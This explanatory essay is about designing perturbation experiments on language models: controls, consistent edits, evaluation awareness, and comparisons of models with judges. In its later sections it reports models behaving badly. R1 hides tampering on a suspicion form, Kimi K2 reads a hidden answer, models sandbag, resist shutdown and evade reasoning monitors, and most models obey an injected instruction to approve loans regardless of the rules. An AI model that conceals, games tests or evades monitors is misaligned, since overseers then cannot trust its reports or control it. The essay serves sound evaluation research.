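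They tested this on 40 popular supermarket products, setting each product's price in the prompt at 11 levels from zero to twice its regular price on Walmart's website. They left blanks in the prompt for other facts and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fill them in. When the stated price was higher, the model tended to fill in a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a rival product and more days until the product expired. They did not measure whether the stated price also changed the product's assumed quality or the assumed season, though it plausibly could.

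Next, Gui and Toubia asked the model whether the customer would buy the product, drawing 50 answers for each product and price, and put the same question to 991 people in the United States. The people bought less as the price rose, but the model's purchases rose at first and then fell, even when they left out the price of zero. The facts the model filled in could explain this, since a low price is less attractive if the milk expires tomorrow or cost the same last week. This explanation is unproven, because a model can name a rival's price when asked without using it to decide whether to buy.

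A simple equation shows how large the error can be. Let *D* be the price, *Y* the decision to buy, *β* the true effect of price and *U* the combined influence of everything the prompt leaves out:

*Y* = *βD* + *U*.

An experimenter who varies *D* and measures the change in *Y* will estimate

*β* + Cov(*U*, *D*)/Var(*D*),

where the second term is the amount by which *U* changes, on average, for each extra dollar of price. Random assignment makes that term zero for people, apart from chance. Suppose an extra dollar really lowers the chance of buying by 10 points, but the model also assumes that rivals charge more, which raises the chance by 7. The experiment will show a fall of only 3 points.

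Gui and Toubia blame the ambiguity of the prompt, which they expect to affect better models too. "The product is priced at $8" can stand for two questions. One is what the customer does if the researcher sets the price to $8 and changes nothing else, written P(*Y* | do(*D*)). The other is what the customer does on occasions when the price happens to be $8, written P(*Y* | *D*). These questions have different answers, so no model can get both right from the same prompt.

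Whether an inference counts as a confound therefore depends on what the experimenter wants to know. If a shop wants to predict how its agent will treat expensive orders, it should let the agent make its usual assumptions about the people who place them. But the shop has to keep those assumptions constant if it wants to know whether the price itself sways the agent.

### Why adding detail can make things worse

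Stating the missing facts may not solve the problem and can create a new one. Gui and Toubia first gave the model 500 invented customers per product, including their ages, incomes and jobs, which made the answers more realistic but did not solve the problem. They then told the model that a rival to Coca-Cola cost $8.26. The simulated customers now bought Coca-Cola at $8.26 or less and refused it above that price. Real shoppers don't behave like this, because many of them have a favourite drink or never look at the other price. Stating the rival's price stopped the model from inferring it but also gave that price far too much influence on the choice. Gui and Toubia note that conjoint surveys of people can exaggerate minor attributes in the same way.

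Gui and Toubia also measured this trade-off against the choices of real people whose traits an earlier survey had recorded. When the prompt gave 14 demographic facts about each person, the model's predicted chance of a purchase was wrong by 0.225 on average. Adding a score for how easily the person spends money cut the error to 0.097. When they expanded the list to 30 entries by adding attitudes to risk, financial knowledge, personality and other traits, the error rose to 0.193. They suggest the model gave too much weight to traits that hardly matter in a supermarket, but they did not test this explanation directly.

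Their remedy is to tell the model how the experiment is designed. They revise the prompt to say that a customer is answering a survey, which draws the price at random from a stated range. It adds that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the random draw. This reduced the error in every OpenAI model they tried, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1 and just over 60 percent. For GPT-4o mini, the error fell from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still large. Training the model on the survey answers helped much more, reducing the error to 0.134, and revealing the design during both training and testing reduced it to 0.113.

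The revised prompt is itself confounded, because it also changed the model's assigned role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers. Some of the improvement may come from that change.

Gui and Toubia say the remedy has almost no downside, which is fair if the aim is to forecast what people will buy. It has a larger downside when the aim is to learn how a model makes its own decisions. Telling a refund agent that the experimenter drew the delivery date at random also reveals that the customer is fictional and that someone is measuring the agent's response to dates. The test then shows only how the agent behaves when told it is in an experiment. It is usually better to choose values that distinguish between the explanations, such as 29 and 31 days, or to put the missing fact where it would normally appear. For example, a warehouse note saying that the kettle is unused would remove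 the uncertainty about wear. The experimenter should then check how much the note alone changes decisions, since it could become as prominent as the rival's price.

Sometimes researchers want to study what a model infers from an edit. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether models that screen job applicants infer race from a college. They removed names from real CVs and added membership of an alumni network at either Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. A college also suggests prestige, region and field of study, so they chose colleges of similar standing in the same two cities, Washington and Atlanta. The models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse.

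They then used a separate set of invented cases to find the pattern in the models' internal activity that distinguished Black from white applicants, and set it to a neutral midpoint while the models read the CVs. The preference for Howard and Morehouse shrank considerably. This is good evidence that race was part of what the models inferred, though the pattern could also carry other information correlated with race. Experimenters can't do this with a commercial model if they can't access its internal activity, so they have to rely on matching the alternatives as closely as possible.

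### Length, tone and stray information

Text that seems irrelevant can also affect a decision in several ways at once. Suppose an experimenter tests whether emotional appeals sway the refund agent by adding a paragraph in which a late customer describes a frightening hospital stay. Besides adding emotion, the paragraph lengthens the message, separates the rule from the dates, and gives an excuse that a human manager might accept.

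A length-matched control is a passage of the same length, in the same place, without the feature of interest. Here it could be a paragraph about the customer's garden. Another version could mention the hospital stay in one flat sentence and fill the remaining space with the garden. Suppose the agent approves late returns at these rates:

| Added text | Approvals |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Garden | 18% |
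| Hospital stay, stated flatly, and garden | 24% |
| Hospital stay, described emotionally | 25% |

An experimenter who compared only the first and last versions would conclude that emotion raised approvals by 15 points. The controls show that the extra text accounts for 8 of those points, the excuse for 6 and the emotion for 1. With 1,000 runs of each version, each step would have a standard error of 1.5 to 1.9 points, so the effects of the extra text and the excuse would be clear, but the effect of emotion could be chance.

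Control passages should be matched for length in tokens, and a test should use several of them because any one may carry information of its own. For example, a long description of an expensive garden suggests a wealthy customer. Similarly, a rewrite that makes a request more polite often makes it vaguer, so the agent may be responding to a missing order number rather than to the change in tone.

Even labels and punctuation can have large effects. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes an experiment in which Oh and Demberg changed the labels on moral dilemmas from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". This reversed many of the preferences earlier researchers had found in GPT models. Rephrasing the instruction to answer in one word as a question also altered some judgments. An experimenter who rewrites a scenario and tidies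 its layout at the same time therefore can't tell which change affected the decision.

### Cases that could not happen

An edit can change only the intended variable and still produce a situation that makes no sense. This happens easily when a program chooses several attributes at random, as in a conjoint experiment. The program may describe a surgeon who never finished school, or a kettle that broke after a week of use while its box was still sealed. The model's decision in such a case may be poor evidence of how it treats real ones.

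Survey researchers usually stop the program from drawing impossible combinations, but the attributes are then no longer independent. Suppose a shop's agent considers both the reason for a return and whether the box is open, and the experimenter rules out faulty kettles in sealed boxes. When customers have merely changed their minds, the agent approves 60 percent of opened kettles and 90 percent of sealed ones. It approves 80 percent of faulty kettles, all of which are opened. If half of the change-of-mind returns are sealed, their average approval rate is 75 percent, and a fault seems to add only 5 points. The right comparison is among opened kettles only, where a fault adds 20 points, because it doesn't mix the effect of the fault with the effect of the open box.

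Some edits produce combinations that are rare but possible, such as a customer who returns 15 kettles in a month. Experimenters can keep these cases, since a shop may particularly want to know how its agent treats fraud, and report the results with and without them.

Machine-learning researchers have a parallel problem when they measure feature importance, which is how much a model relies on each of its inputs. One common method shuffles a single input across cases, so that each case gets another's value, and measures how much the model's errors grow:

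*I* = E[*L*(*f*(*x̃*ⱼ, *x*₋ⱼ), *y*)] − E[*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)].

Here *f* is the model, *y* is the right answer and *L* is the size of the error. The input under study is changed to *x̃*ⱼ, and the other inputs, *x*₋ⱼ, stay the same. Suppose the inputs for each returned product include a delivery date, a return date and the number of days between them. Shuffling only the number of days could give a kettle delivered on 1 March and returned on 13 March a gap of 41 days instead of 12. The training data contained no such case, so the model's errors there may have little to do with how it normally uses the number.

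The shuffle can instead draw the new value only from cases where the other inputs are similar. This keeps the cases realistic but changes what the test measures. Because the two dates determine the number of days, the shuffle will always put the same number back and give it an importance of zero, even if the model uses no other input. Another option is to delete the input and retrain the model without it. This also avoids unrealistic cases, but it measures what a new model can do without the input, and outsiders can't retrain a commercial language model.

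Another drawback of deleting part of a prompt is that the gap can be informative. An order with no delivery date, for example, looks as if it never arrived, which is a good reason for a refund. Replacing the date with another plausible one is generally safer than removing it.

### Cases with too little detail

A test can also be unrealistic because it leaves out what a real case would contain. Earlier studies had found that an instruction not to discriminate removed most racial and gender bias when language models screened job applicants. Karvonen and Marks repeated the tests with the same kind of short prompt and got the same result. In the four open models they tried, interview recommendation rates differed by less than about 2 percentage points between races.

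When the prompts also included details a company would normally give, such as its name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, all four models began to favour Black applicants over white ones, even though the prompts still included an instruction not to discriminate. For Mistral Small, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Adding a description of Meta produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across all the tests, the largest differences in interview rates were about 12 points, and every bias that appeared favoured Black or female applicants.

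The bias depended on combinations of details that were hard to predict. When the commercial models had to reason before answering, the description of Meta no longer produced a measurable gap, but the gap returned when the prompt said the company wanted only the top 10 percent of candidates. That instruction also changes how many candidates a model accepts, and therefore how large a gap can appear. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone when given the instruction, so Karvonen and Marks had to use the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead.

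They suspected that Meta's remarks about people from all backgrounds caused the bias, but removing those remarks left it about the same size. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir also produced it. It is unclear which part of the added text matters. Adding a passage of the same length on another subject would help show whether the content matters at all. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the result is a strong reason not to trust a finding of invariance from a bare prompt. An agent that ignores a customer's name in a three-line request may be influenced by it when the prompt also includes a full order history and the shop's policies.

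### Edits that contradict the rest of the prompt

A longer, more realistic prompt has more places where the edited fact may also appear, and an edit can miss them. Suppose the experimenter changes the order record to say that the kettle came back after 41 days, but leaves an earlier message in which the customer writes, "I sent it back after 12 days." Given this conflict, the agent may go by the record and refuse, or go by the customer's message and approve. It may also ask for proof of postage, or treat the whole situation as a test.

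Counting approvals hides these differences. Suppose that in 100 runs the agent refuses 55 times because of the record, approves 30 times because of the message and asks for proof 15 times. It appears to respond to the edit 55 percent of the time. If the message were corrected to match the record, the agent might refuse 90 times. The inconsistent version measures which document the agent trusts, which is reasonable if the experimenter intended to study that. A web agent faces a similar conflict if the experimenter changes the page but not its list of available actions.

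The simplest way to keep an edit consistent is to store each fact once and have a program write it into every document that mentions it. The program also has to update anything that follows from the fact, such as the courier's tracking history, the dates on messages and any remark that the deadline is near. A consistent edit changes text in many places, and the agent could react to the amount of change instead of its meaning. A good control moves the delivery date and the return date by the same number of days. This changes most of the same places, but the kettle still comes back after 12 days and the right decision stays the same.

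The model's own earlier messages need particular care. If the agent promised a refund earlier in the history and the experimenter then changes the return date to after the deadline, the agent may still approve the refund because of that promise. An experiment by Aditya and Gerson shows that this influence can be strong.

Researchers gave models an easy mathematics test, followed by a form asking whether anything about the test had seemed suspicious. The files included a note that the researchers had written to look as if it came from an earlier copy of the same model. According to the note, the earlier copy had replaced hard questions with easy ones so that the evaluators could not assess the model for use in autonomous weapons, and had then hidden this on the form. DeepSeek's R1 model concealed the tampering in 46.9 percent of runs. When the researchers changed the note so that a whistleblowing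 developer had replaced the questions, the rate fell to 7.4 percent. The other models' rates in this comparison fell much less, by half at most.

R1's written reasoning suggests why, since it often included the remark that R1 was the same model that had written the note and should act consistently. Aditya and Gerson checked two other explanations, and the results support neither. R1 seems to have treated the question about suspicious things as covering the note, because it hid the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs when the note said that the earlier copy had changed the questions for fun. R1 also does not seem to have found its own notes more believable than a developer's, because it expressed doubt about them at similar rates, 12.2 and 16.6 percent.

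Aditya and Gerson then had R1 rewrite any sentence about the earlier copy's identity as it reasoned, and concealment fell from 46.9 to 33.0 percent. So these sentences contributed to the decision, but removing them had a much smaller effect than changing the author did. R1 also hid the tampering much less often when the note did not end with the line "I hope you understand why I did this", so the desire for consistency was evidently not enough on its own to produce the original rate of concealment. Aditya and Gerson leave open what exactly R1 was trying to be consistent with.

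A conversation history can drive a model's decision even when the model never did what the history describes. The experimenter can rewrite the agent's earlier replies to fit the new facts, or make the edit before the agent has said anything about the case. Testing a version in which a human employee made the same promise would show how much the agent's own commitment matters.

### When the model suspects a test

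Contradictions and odd details can also reveal that a situation isn't real. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is probably testing it. It threatens any test of behaviour, because a model that behaves better when it expects evaluators to be watching will look safer or fairer than it is in ordinary use. Perturbation tests have a particular problem if the edited prompt arouses more suspicion than the original, because the difference in decisions then includes the effect of the suspicion as well as that of the new fact.

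An agent can notice that a setting is artificial without knowing what is being tested. It may see a customer called "Test User" of "123 Example Street" and conclude that the order is fictional, without knowing whether the experimenter is interested in deadlines, manners or privacy. Aditya and Gerson call this simulation awareness. They reserve "evaluation awareness proper" for a model that infers which property is under test and adjusts its behaviour to get a good result. Simulation awareness worries them less, because a model that doesn't know what evaluators are measuring can't easily game the test. The distinction is hard to draw in practice. If the only unusual thing about an order is that the customer returned it on day 31, an agent that suspects a test can probably guess what the test is about.

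Experimenters can search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. Aditya and Gerson found that a model asked to improve a funding email behaved almost the same in runs with and without such remarks. That is mildly reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

They also left the runs with such remarks out of their analysis. This is reasonable if suspicion is rare and equally frequent in both versions, but it can bias the result if the edit itself causes suspicion. Suppose the late return makes the refund agent suspicious in 40 of 100 runs, and the agent refuses in all 40 because it has read the record closely. In the other 60 runs it approves 20 times. The approval rate is 20 percent over all the runs, but excluding the suspicious ones raises it to 33 percent and makes the agent look more careless than it is. It is better to report the result with and without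 the exclusion, along with the rate of suspicion for each version.

The problem is more pressing with newer models. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and told researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. A year later, according to the news site Forkast, the safety organisation Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1 percent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model reasoned at length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's capabilities and safety, warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable and should be considered together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

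Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) summarises the main findings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-6 Astra already recognised tests without saying so, and expects future versions to be aware of evaluation all the time unless OpenAI changes course. Even without that forecast, which goes beyond the figures, experimenters can no longer assume that a current model believes an invented situation is real, or that its reasoning will reveal when it doesn't.

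Real records with personal details replaced look less like a test than invented ones. An experimenter can also try both delivery dates in a convincing order file and in an obviously artificial one. If the date has the same effect in both files, the effect probably isn't due to the agent recognizing a test. If the agent enforces the deadline only in the artificial file, that result is weak evidence of how it will treat customers.

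### Building a situation that can give an answer

In a 2026 companion post, Gerson and Aditya offer five principles for designing environments, their term for situations in which to investigate a model's motives. They base the principles on more than 20 environments that they built and revised.

- The behaviour should have uncertain causes. When a maths tutor with orders not to reveal answers refuses to reveal one, the explanation is obvious and there is little to investigate.
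- It should be surprising. If a model does what its training would lead anyone to expect, it is hard to rule out that training as the whole explanation.
- The user's intent should be clear. Some models that seemed to resist being shut down stopped doing so once their instructions said plainly that shutdown came first.
- The environment should not nudge the model toward the behaviour. In one of their environments, a note told the model to leave a file out of its report and explained that this would save it from retraining. A model that complied might have wanted to avoid retraining, or might just have followed the note.
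- The environment should be realistic. In a guessing game, they left the location of the answer in the program's code. A model that read the answer might have been cheating, or might have taken the game for a puzzle with a hidden trick.

Uncertain causes and surprise matter to researchers who want difficult cases to practise on. A shop testing its refund agent doesn't need them, because it has to know whether the agent applies the deadline even if everyone expects it to. Any perturbation test needs clear instructions, a realistic scenario and no nudges. Otherwise, an edit may change how the model interprets its instructions, and the experimenter will mistake this for a change in its priorities.

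Gerson and Aditya's own work shows how hard it is to satisfy the principles together. The tampering note that R1 read described both a deception and a reason for it, much like the note about the omitted file. Removing one friendly sentence made R1 deceive less. Gerson and Aditya say that current models rarely misbehave consistently unless the scenario is somewhat contrived, so researchers who remove every nudge may have no behaviour left to explain.

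The guessing game also shows that an edit can have an unintended effect that the decisions alone would not reveal. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking read the hidden answer in 76.8 percent of runs when the prompt described the game as a serious assessment. Aditya and Gerson rewrote the prompt to describe a casual game, to test whether the stakes mattered, and the rate fell to 56.5 percent. But the model's reasoning now referred more often to hacking contests, in which finding a loophole is the point. The casual wording had removed one reason to read the answer and added another, so the 20-point fall probably understates the effect of the serious framing.

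An edit can also fail to change the intended variable. In a test where models deliberately scored badly, the researchers added a sentence saying they wanted to measure the model's full ability. R1 often quoted the sentence but underperformed anyway, because it gave more weight to another document that seemed to reward low scores.

### Checking an edit before trusting its result

These problems suggest a procedure an experimenter can follow before the main test. The change from 12 to 45 days is again the example.

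1. Write down what the edit should change, what it should leave alone and which other explanations are possible. For each explanation, predict what the agent will do. If the deadline and the wear on the kettle predict the same decisions, choose different dates.

2. Find every statement that depends on the edited fact, including the agent's own earlier replies, and update them all. Compare the two finished prompts line by line to make sure that nothing else differs.

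3. Show both versions to people who know the work, without telling them which is the original, and ask whether each could be a real case. Revise any version that they find odd.

4. In separate runs, ask the model what it believes about the case. It should give 12 days for one version and 45 for the other. Its answers about the kettle's condition, the customer's honesty and whether the case is real should stay about the same. Keep these questions out of the main test, where they would draw attention to the facts they mention. A model's answers don't prove what it uses to decide, but a large difference in its beliefs about the kettle's condition is a clear warning.

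5. Run the controls. Moving both dates together shows how the agent reacts to altered dates when the number of days stays the same. If the edit adds text, include a passage of the same length. If the edit is cosmetic, add a positive control.

6. Read a sample of runs from each version. Look for contradictions, mentions of a test and reasons that have nothing to do with the edited fact. Finding none is only weak evidence that the edit worked. When Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision had changed with the applicant's race or gender, its reasoning never mentioned either.

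7. Make the same change in another way. Instead of a later return, the file could show an earlier delivery, or a courier's scan could supply the date. Each version will have its own side effects, so if they all move the decision by a similar amount, the number of days is the likeliest cause.

8. If any check fails, revise the edit and repeat the checks. Then collect fresh runs for the main test, so that the choice of wording doesn't bias the result.

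## Experiments on decisions governed by written rules

A written rule specifies in advance which facts should count. If a lender requires a credit score of at least 680, it should refuse an applicant who scores 672 and accept one who scores 700, regardless of how sad their letters are. Language models usually apply such rules correctly, while judges in similar experiments often don't. Legal scholars disagree about whether this difference is a failing of the judges or of the models.

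### Sad stories and credit scores

In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Jon Chun and Katherine Elkins had eight models act as a loan underwriter, an emergency triage nurse and a grade appeals officer, with three cases for each role. The prompt gave the rules, the facts and a statement from the applicant, patient or student. The statement was an emotional plea in one version and a neutral passage in another, with lengths within 10 percent of each other. A third version changed a fact that determined the correct decision. For example, the model should refuse a loan applicant with a credit score of 672, whether the applicant writes about the danger of losing a home or about a botanical garden, but should approve the loan when the score is changed to 700.

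On average, the pleas had almost no effect on approvals, and the stronger of the three levels did no better than the weakest. Mistral-7B was the only model whose 95 percent interval excluded zero, and it approved slightly less often after a sad story. Its rate of unusable answers also differed between the two versions, so this difference may not be real.

Chun and Elkins report the overall effect as Cohen's *h*, which measures the distance between two proportions:

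*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₀.

Like an odds ratio, *h* gives more weight to changes near 0 and 100 percent. A rise from 50 to 55 percent gives an *h* of 0.10, while a rise from 1 to 6 percent gives 0.29. The stories had an *h* of 0.003, which is a change of roughly a seventh of a percentage point at an approval rate of 35 percent, about the average in the experiment. An *h* of 0.3 would raise that rate to 50 percent, and an *h* of 0.8 would raise it to 74 percent.

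The cases were easy, however. The four most capable models agreed with one another 99.7 percent of the time. Ceiling and floor effects could be hiding some of the stories' influence.

Chun and Elkins therefore added three borderline cases. In the first, a loan applicant barely met every threshold, but the models approved the loan in every run, so the case was not borderline in practice. In the second, a triage patient had uncertain symptoms, and the story's effect was −0.6 points, with an interval from −11 to +11. The third was a grade appeal by a student who had finished 40 percent of an assignment, under a rule that required "substantial progress". The sad story raised approvals by 8.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to +17.9. The effect was 50 points for Llama-3-8B and 37 for Grok 4.1 Fast. Chun and Elkins treat this as a lead for further research, because it was the largest of many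 comparisons and could be due to chance. Still, a story can affect a decision more when the rule leaves the answer open.

### Missed changes of fact

The models succeeded 82.2 percent of the time when the facts changed, which points to a bigger weakness than any found with the sad stories. They succeeded 97 to 100 percent of the time in the four loan and triage cases, and nearly all the failures came from two grade appeals. Chun and Elkins give figures of 44.1 and 55.3 percent for these appeals without making clear whether they are pass rates or failure rates, but either way the models got about half the runs wrong. Overall scores ranged from 66.4 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 94.8 percent for DeepSeek V3. A model that always got the loan and triage cases right and both grade appeals wrong would score about the same as Grok.

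The rules for grade appeals may be partly to blame. One rule requires outside proof, such as a medical note, for any appeal made more than 24 hours after the deadline. Another requires the finished assignment or a dated draft. In the first case, the student has no proof, so the officer should refuse. If the edited file adds a medical note but no draft, a strict reader would still refuse, and the test would wrongly count that refusal as a failure. In the second case, the student has a system log of a failed upload. Chun and Elkins count approval as correct, although neither rule mentions technical faults.

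They attribute the failures to the difficulty of interpreting these rules, not to a general tendency to keep decisions unchanged. The loan and triage results support this explanation. But those decisions mostly involve comparing a number with a threshold, so the experiment shows good responsiveness only for rules of that kind.

Chun and Elkins wrote five more cases, based on immigration law, with firm thresholds such as whether a sponsor earns enough or whether an applicant sought asylum within 365 days. Emotional stories raised the rate of favourable decisions by 0.8 percentage points (interval 0.4 to 1.1). Almost all of this came from Llama-3-8B, whose rate rose by 6.1 points, while six models did not change at all. Stories of torture and persecution had no effect on any model's decision about the asylum deadline.

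| Model | Effect of story (points) | Correct after changed fact |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0 | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.0 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.0 | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 80.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | +6.1 | 45.4% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.2 | 40.5% |

Mistral-7B usually made the wrong decision when changed facts altered the right one, so its steadiness on the stories, which nearly matched Claude Haiku 4.5's, is little evidence that it is dependable. Grok scored perfectly here after doing poorly on grade appeals, which suggests that it has trouble with particular rules rather than with changing its decisions.

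### Without the instruction to ignore the story

The prompts in the main experiment labelled the statement "inadmissible" and told the model to ignore it, so the result could simply reflect the model following instructions. Chun and Elkins therefore relabelled the statement "applicant statement" and removed the instruction. The effect of the story was then +1.0 points, with an interval from −2.5 to +4.6. They report this result for all eight models, but an appendix says they ran the test on only three open models.

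Even then, the rules still excluded personal hardship as a reason. In a harder version, Chun and Elkins deleted those clauses and put the statement among the facts of the case. The effect rose to +2.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to +5.8. They call this negligible because 2.4 is within their margin of 3 points, but the interval extends well beyond that margin, so the result fails an equivalence test. The data are consistent both with no effect and with an effect large enough to matter to a lender.

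At least one of the neutral passages was not neutral, since it thanked the officer and asked for a decision "strictly according to the admissible information and applicable rules". This should have widened the gap in approvals between that passage and a plea for an exception, so it doesn't explain why Chun and Elkins found almost no gap. Memory of familiar cut-offs doesn't explain it either. In a smaller test, three models had to apply unusual thresholds, such as a credit score of 723, and they decided every case correctly with or without the story.

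Chun and Elkins also had another model write stronger stories. These changed the approval rate by 0.6 points, with an interval from −3.6 to +4.8. A one-line instruction to approve regardless of the rules raised the rate from 33.8 to 84.8 percent. Seven of the eight models largely followed the instruction, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 kept to the rules. A lender's model could therefore be unaffected by hardship letters and still be controlled by anyone able to insert an instruction.

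### The comparison with people

Chun and Elkins conclude that models are about a hundred times less susceptible than people, but they did not test any people. They took their human figures, an *h* of 0.3 to 0.8, from published research on other tasks, much of it on risky choices described in two ways. In the best-known experiment, 72 percent of people chose a safe option when the wording emphasised lives saved, and 22 percent chose it when the wording emphasised deaths, which is an *h* of about 1. The people in that experiment were not given a rule for choosing or a sad story.

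The closest comparison with people is a review of 48 studies of jurors whom a judge had told to disregard inadmissible evidence. The evidence still affected their verdicts, with an *h* of 0.30 to 0.45. But inadmissible evidence can be true and relevant to guilt, so a juror who is swayed by a confession has a better excuse than a lender who waives a credit requirement because of a moving letter. People are probably easier to sway than these models, but the hundredfold difference is between results on different tasks. Chun and Elkins call testing people on the same cases the most important next step.

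### A war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges and a group of law students had decided in earlier experiments. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed or went against precedent, meaning earlier rulings on the same legal question. If the law is the standard, only the change in precedent should affect the decision.

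GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. The students' decisions showed the same pattern, but sympathy influenced the judges, who followed precedent less closely. Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning that it applies the law as written and disregards everything else.

The evidence about the judges is weaker than the contrast suggests. If the 31 judges were evenly divided, about 15 saw each kind of defendant. With reversal rates near half, a comparison between groups that small has a standard error of 18 percentage points, and an effect must be around 50 points to have an 80 percent chance of being detected. The judges' response to sympathy must have been large to be detected. Their weaker response to precedent is much less certain, because the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The experiment also covers only one case.

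Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it to take sympathy into account. Neither worked, and GPT-4o would mention the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Anthropic's Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, attributes this to the model's architecture. A few failed prompts can't establish that, because training could produce the same result. Posner suggested as much in an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Models learn from published opinions, which give the official legal reasons for a decision and leave out whatever else influenced the judge.

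### Which state's law applies

Posner and Saran's next study, *Silicon Formalism*, used a more technical question. A passenger is hurt in a car accident and sues the friend who was driving, and the judge has to decide which state's law governs the claim. Holger Spamann and Daniel Klerman had already put this problem to 61 federal judges for *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*. They wanted to know whether judges decide more freely under an open-ended standard, such as applying the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, than under a firm rule.

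Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* explains that the experiment varied whether a rule or a standard applied, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska. The state bears on the right answer, so the experiment tests both whether decisions respond to relevant facts and whether they stay the same when irrelevant facts change.

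GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, under both the rule and the standard. So did Google's Gemini 3 Pro, though some other models made errors. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. They followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, as one would expect, but the difference was not statistically significant.

GPT-5's perfect record is good performance on a firm rule, but it is harder to interpret on a standard, which gives the judge some choice. Posner and Saran counted every departure from the straightforward legal answer as an error, but they acknowledge that a judge who departs from it may be using discretion that the standard allows. GPT-5 may have weighed the relevant contacts with each state and found the same answer obvious every time, or it may have treated the standard as a rule. One accident with a clear answer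 can't distinguish these possibilities. A researcher would have to move the contacts gradually from one state to the other, by changing where the driver lives or where the trip began, and see whether the model becomes less certain in the middle.

Models may also be less reliable when they have to interpret a legal text. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, 2025) found that changing the format of a question could lead models to very different legal interpretations, and that the models' answers agreed only weakly to moderately with people's. A model that applies a clear rule perfectly can therefore still be unreliable in judging whether an unclear rule covers a case.

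### Law or justice

In a larger study, *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ori Katz and Eyal Zamir tested what models do when law and fairness conflict. They ran six experiments with short written cases, totaling about 50,000 decisions, and compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

The people balanced law and justice, while the models mostly followed whichever one the instructions named. When Katz and Zamir told the models to follow the law, they largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning. When told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules. Suppose a customer returns a kettle on day 31 because an accident put her in hospital on day 29. Such a model would refuse the refund if told to apply the deadline and approve it if told to be fair. A human manager told to apply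 the deadline might still make an exception.

Katz and Zamir found that models can decide by justice when that is the task, but they seem unable to give weight to the rules and justice at once. GPT-4o may therefore be able to take sympathy into account, even though sympathy did not affect its decisions in the war-crimes experiment. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict a judge's decision, also reduced their formalism somewhat, though they remained far more rigid than people. The same kinds of prompt had failed in *Judge AI*, perhaps because it used a single case, which gave them less chance to work.

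The two studies also differ on precedent, which strongly affected GPT-4o in the war-crimes appeal but had little effect on the models in Katz and Zamir's cases. These findings may be compatible. Precedent was the main source of law in the appeal, so changing it changed the right answer. When a written rule settles the case, a precedent that supports the rule doesn't change the decision of a model that was going to follow the rule anyway.

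### Whether formalism is a weakness

Measured against the written law, the models did better than the judges, and there are good reasons to use that standard. Some people get more sympathy because they write well or resemble the person deciding, and following a rule protects those who don't. Consistency is also valuable in itself. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), every model's criminal sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The researchers take this as a sign that models can sentence more accurately, which assumes that the average is roughly correct. A model that always gave the average sentence would score perfectly on this measure, even if some judges had good reasons to be more lenient or severe.

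Posner and Saran reject the idea that following the law more closely makes a better judge. They write that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", a line that Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, singles out as one of the study's main points. Human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a morally or socially bad result. In support, Posner and Saran argue that professional judges are better at judging than students, and that GPT-4o, which decided the appeal much as the students did, is therefore probably a worse judge than the professionals.

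The argument from experience is weak. Judges can be better than students overall and still be worse at disregarding a defendant's personality. Experienced judges may have learned when a rule defeats its own purpose, but they may also have learned that nobody checks small departures from the rules. The experiment doesn't show which of these explains the judges' decisions, or that their departures from the law led to better results. Remorse, for example, may be a good reason for a lighter sentence, but it has no bearing on whether a lower court read the precedents correctly.

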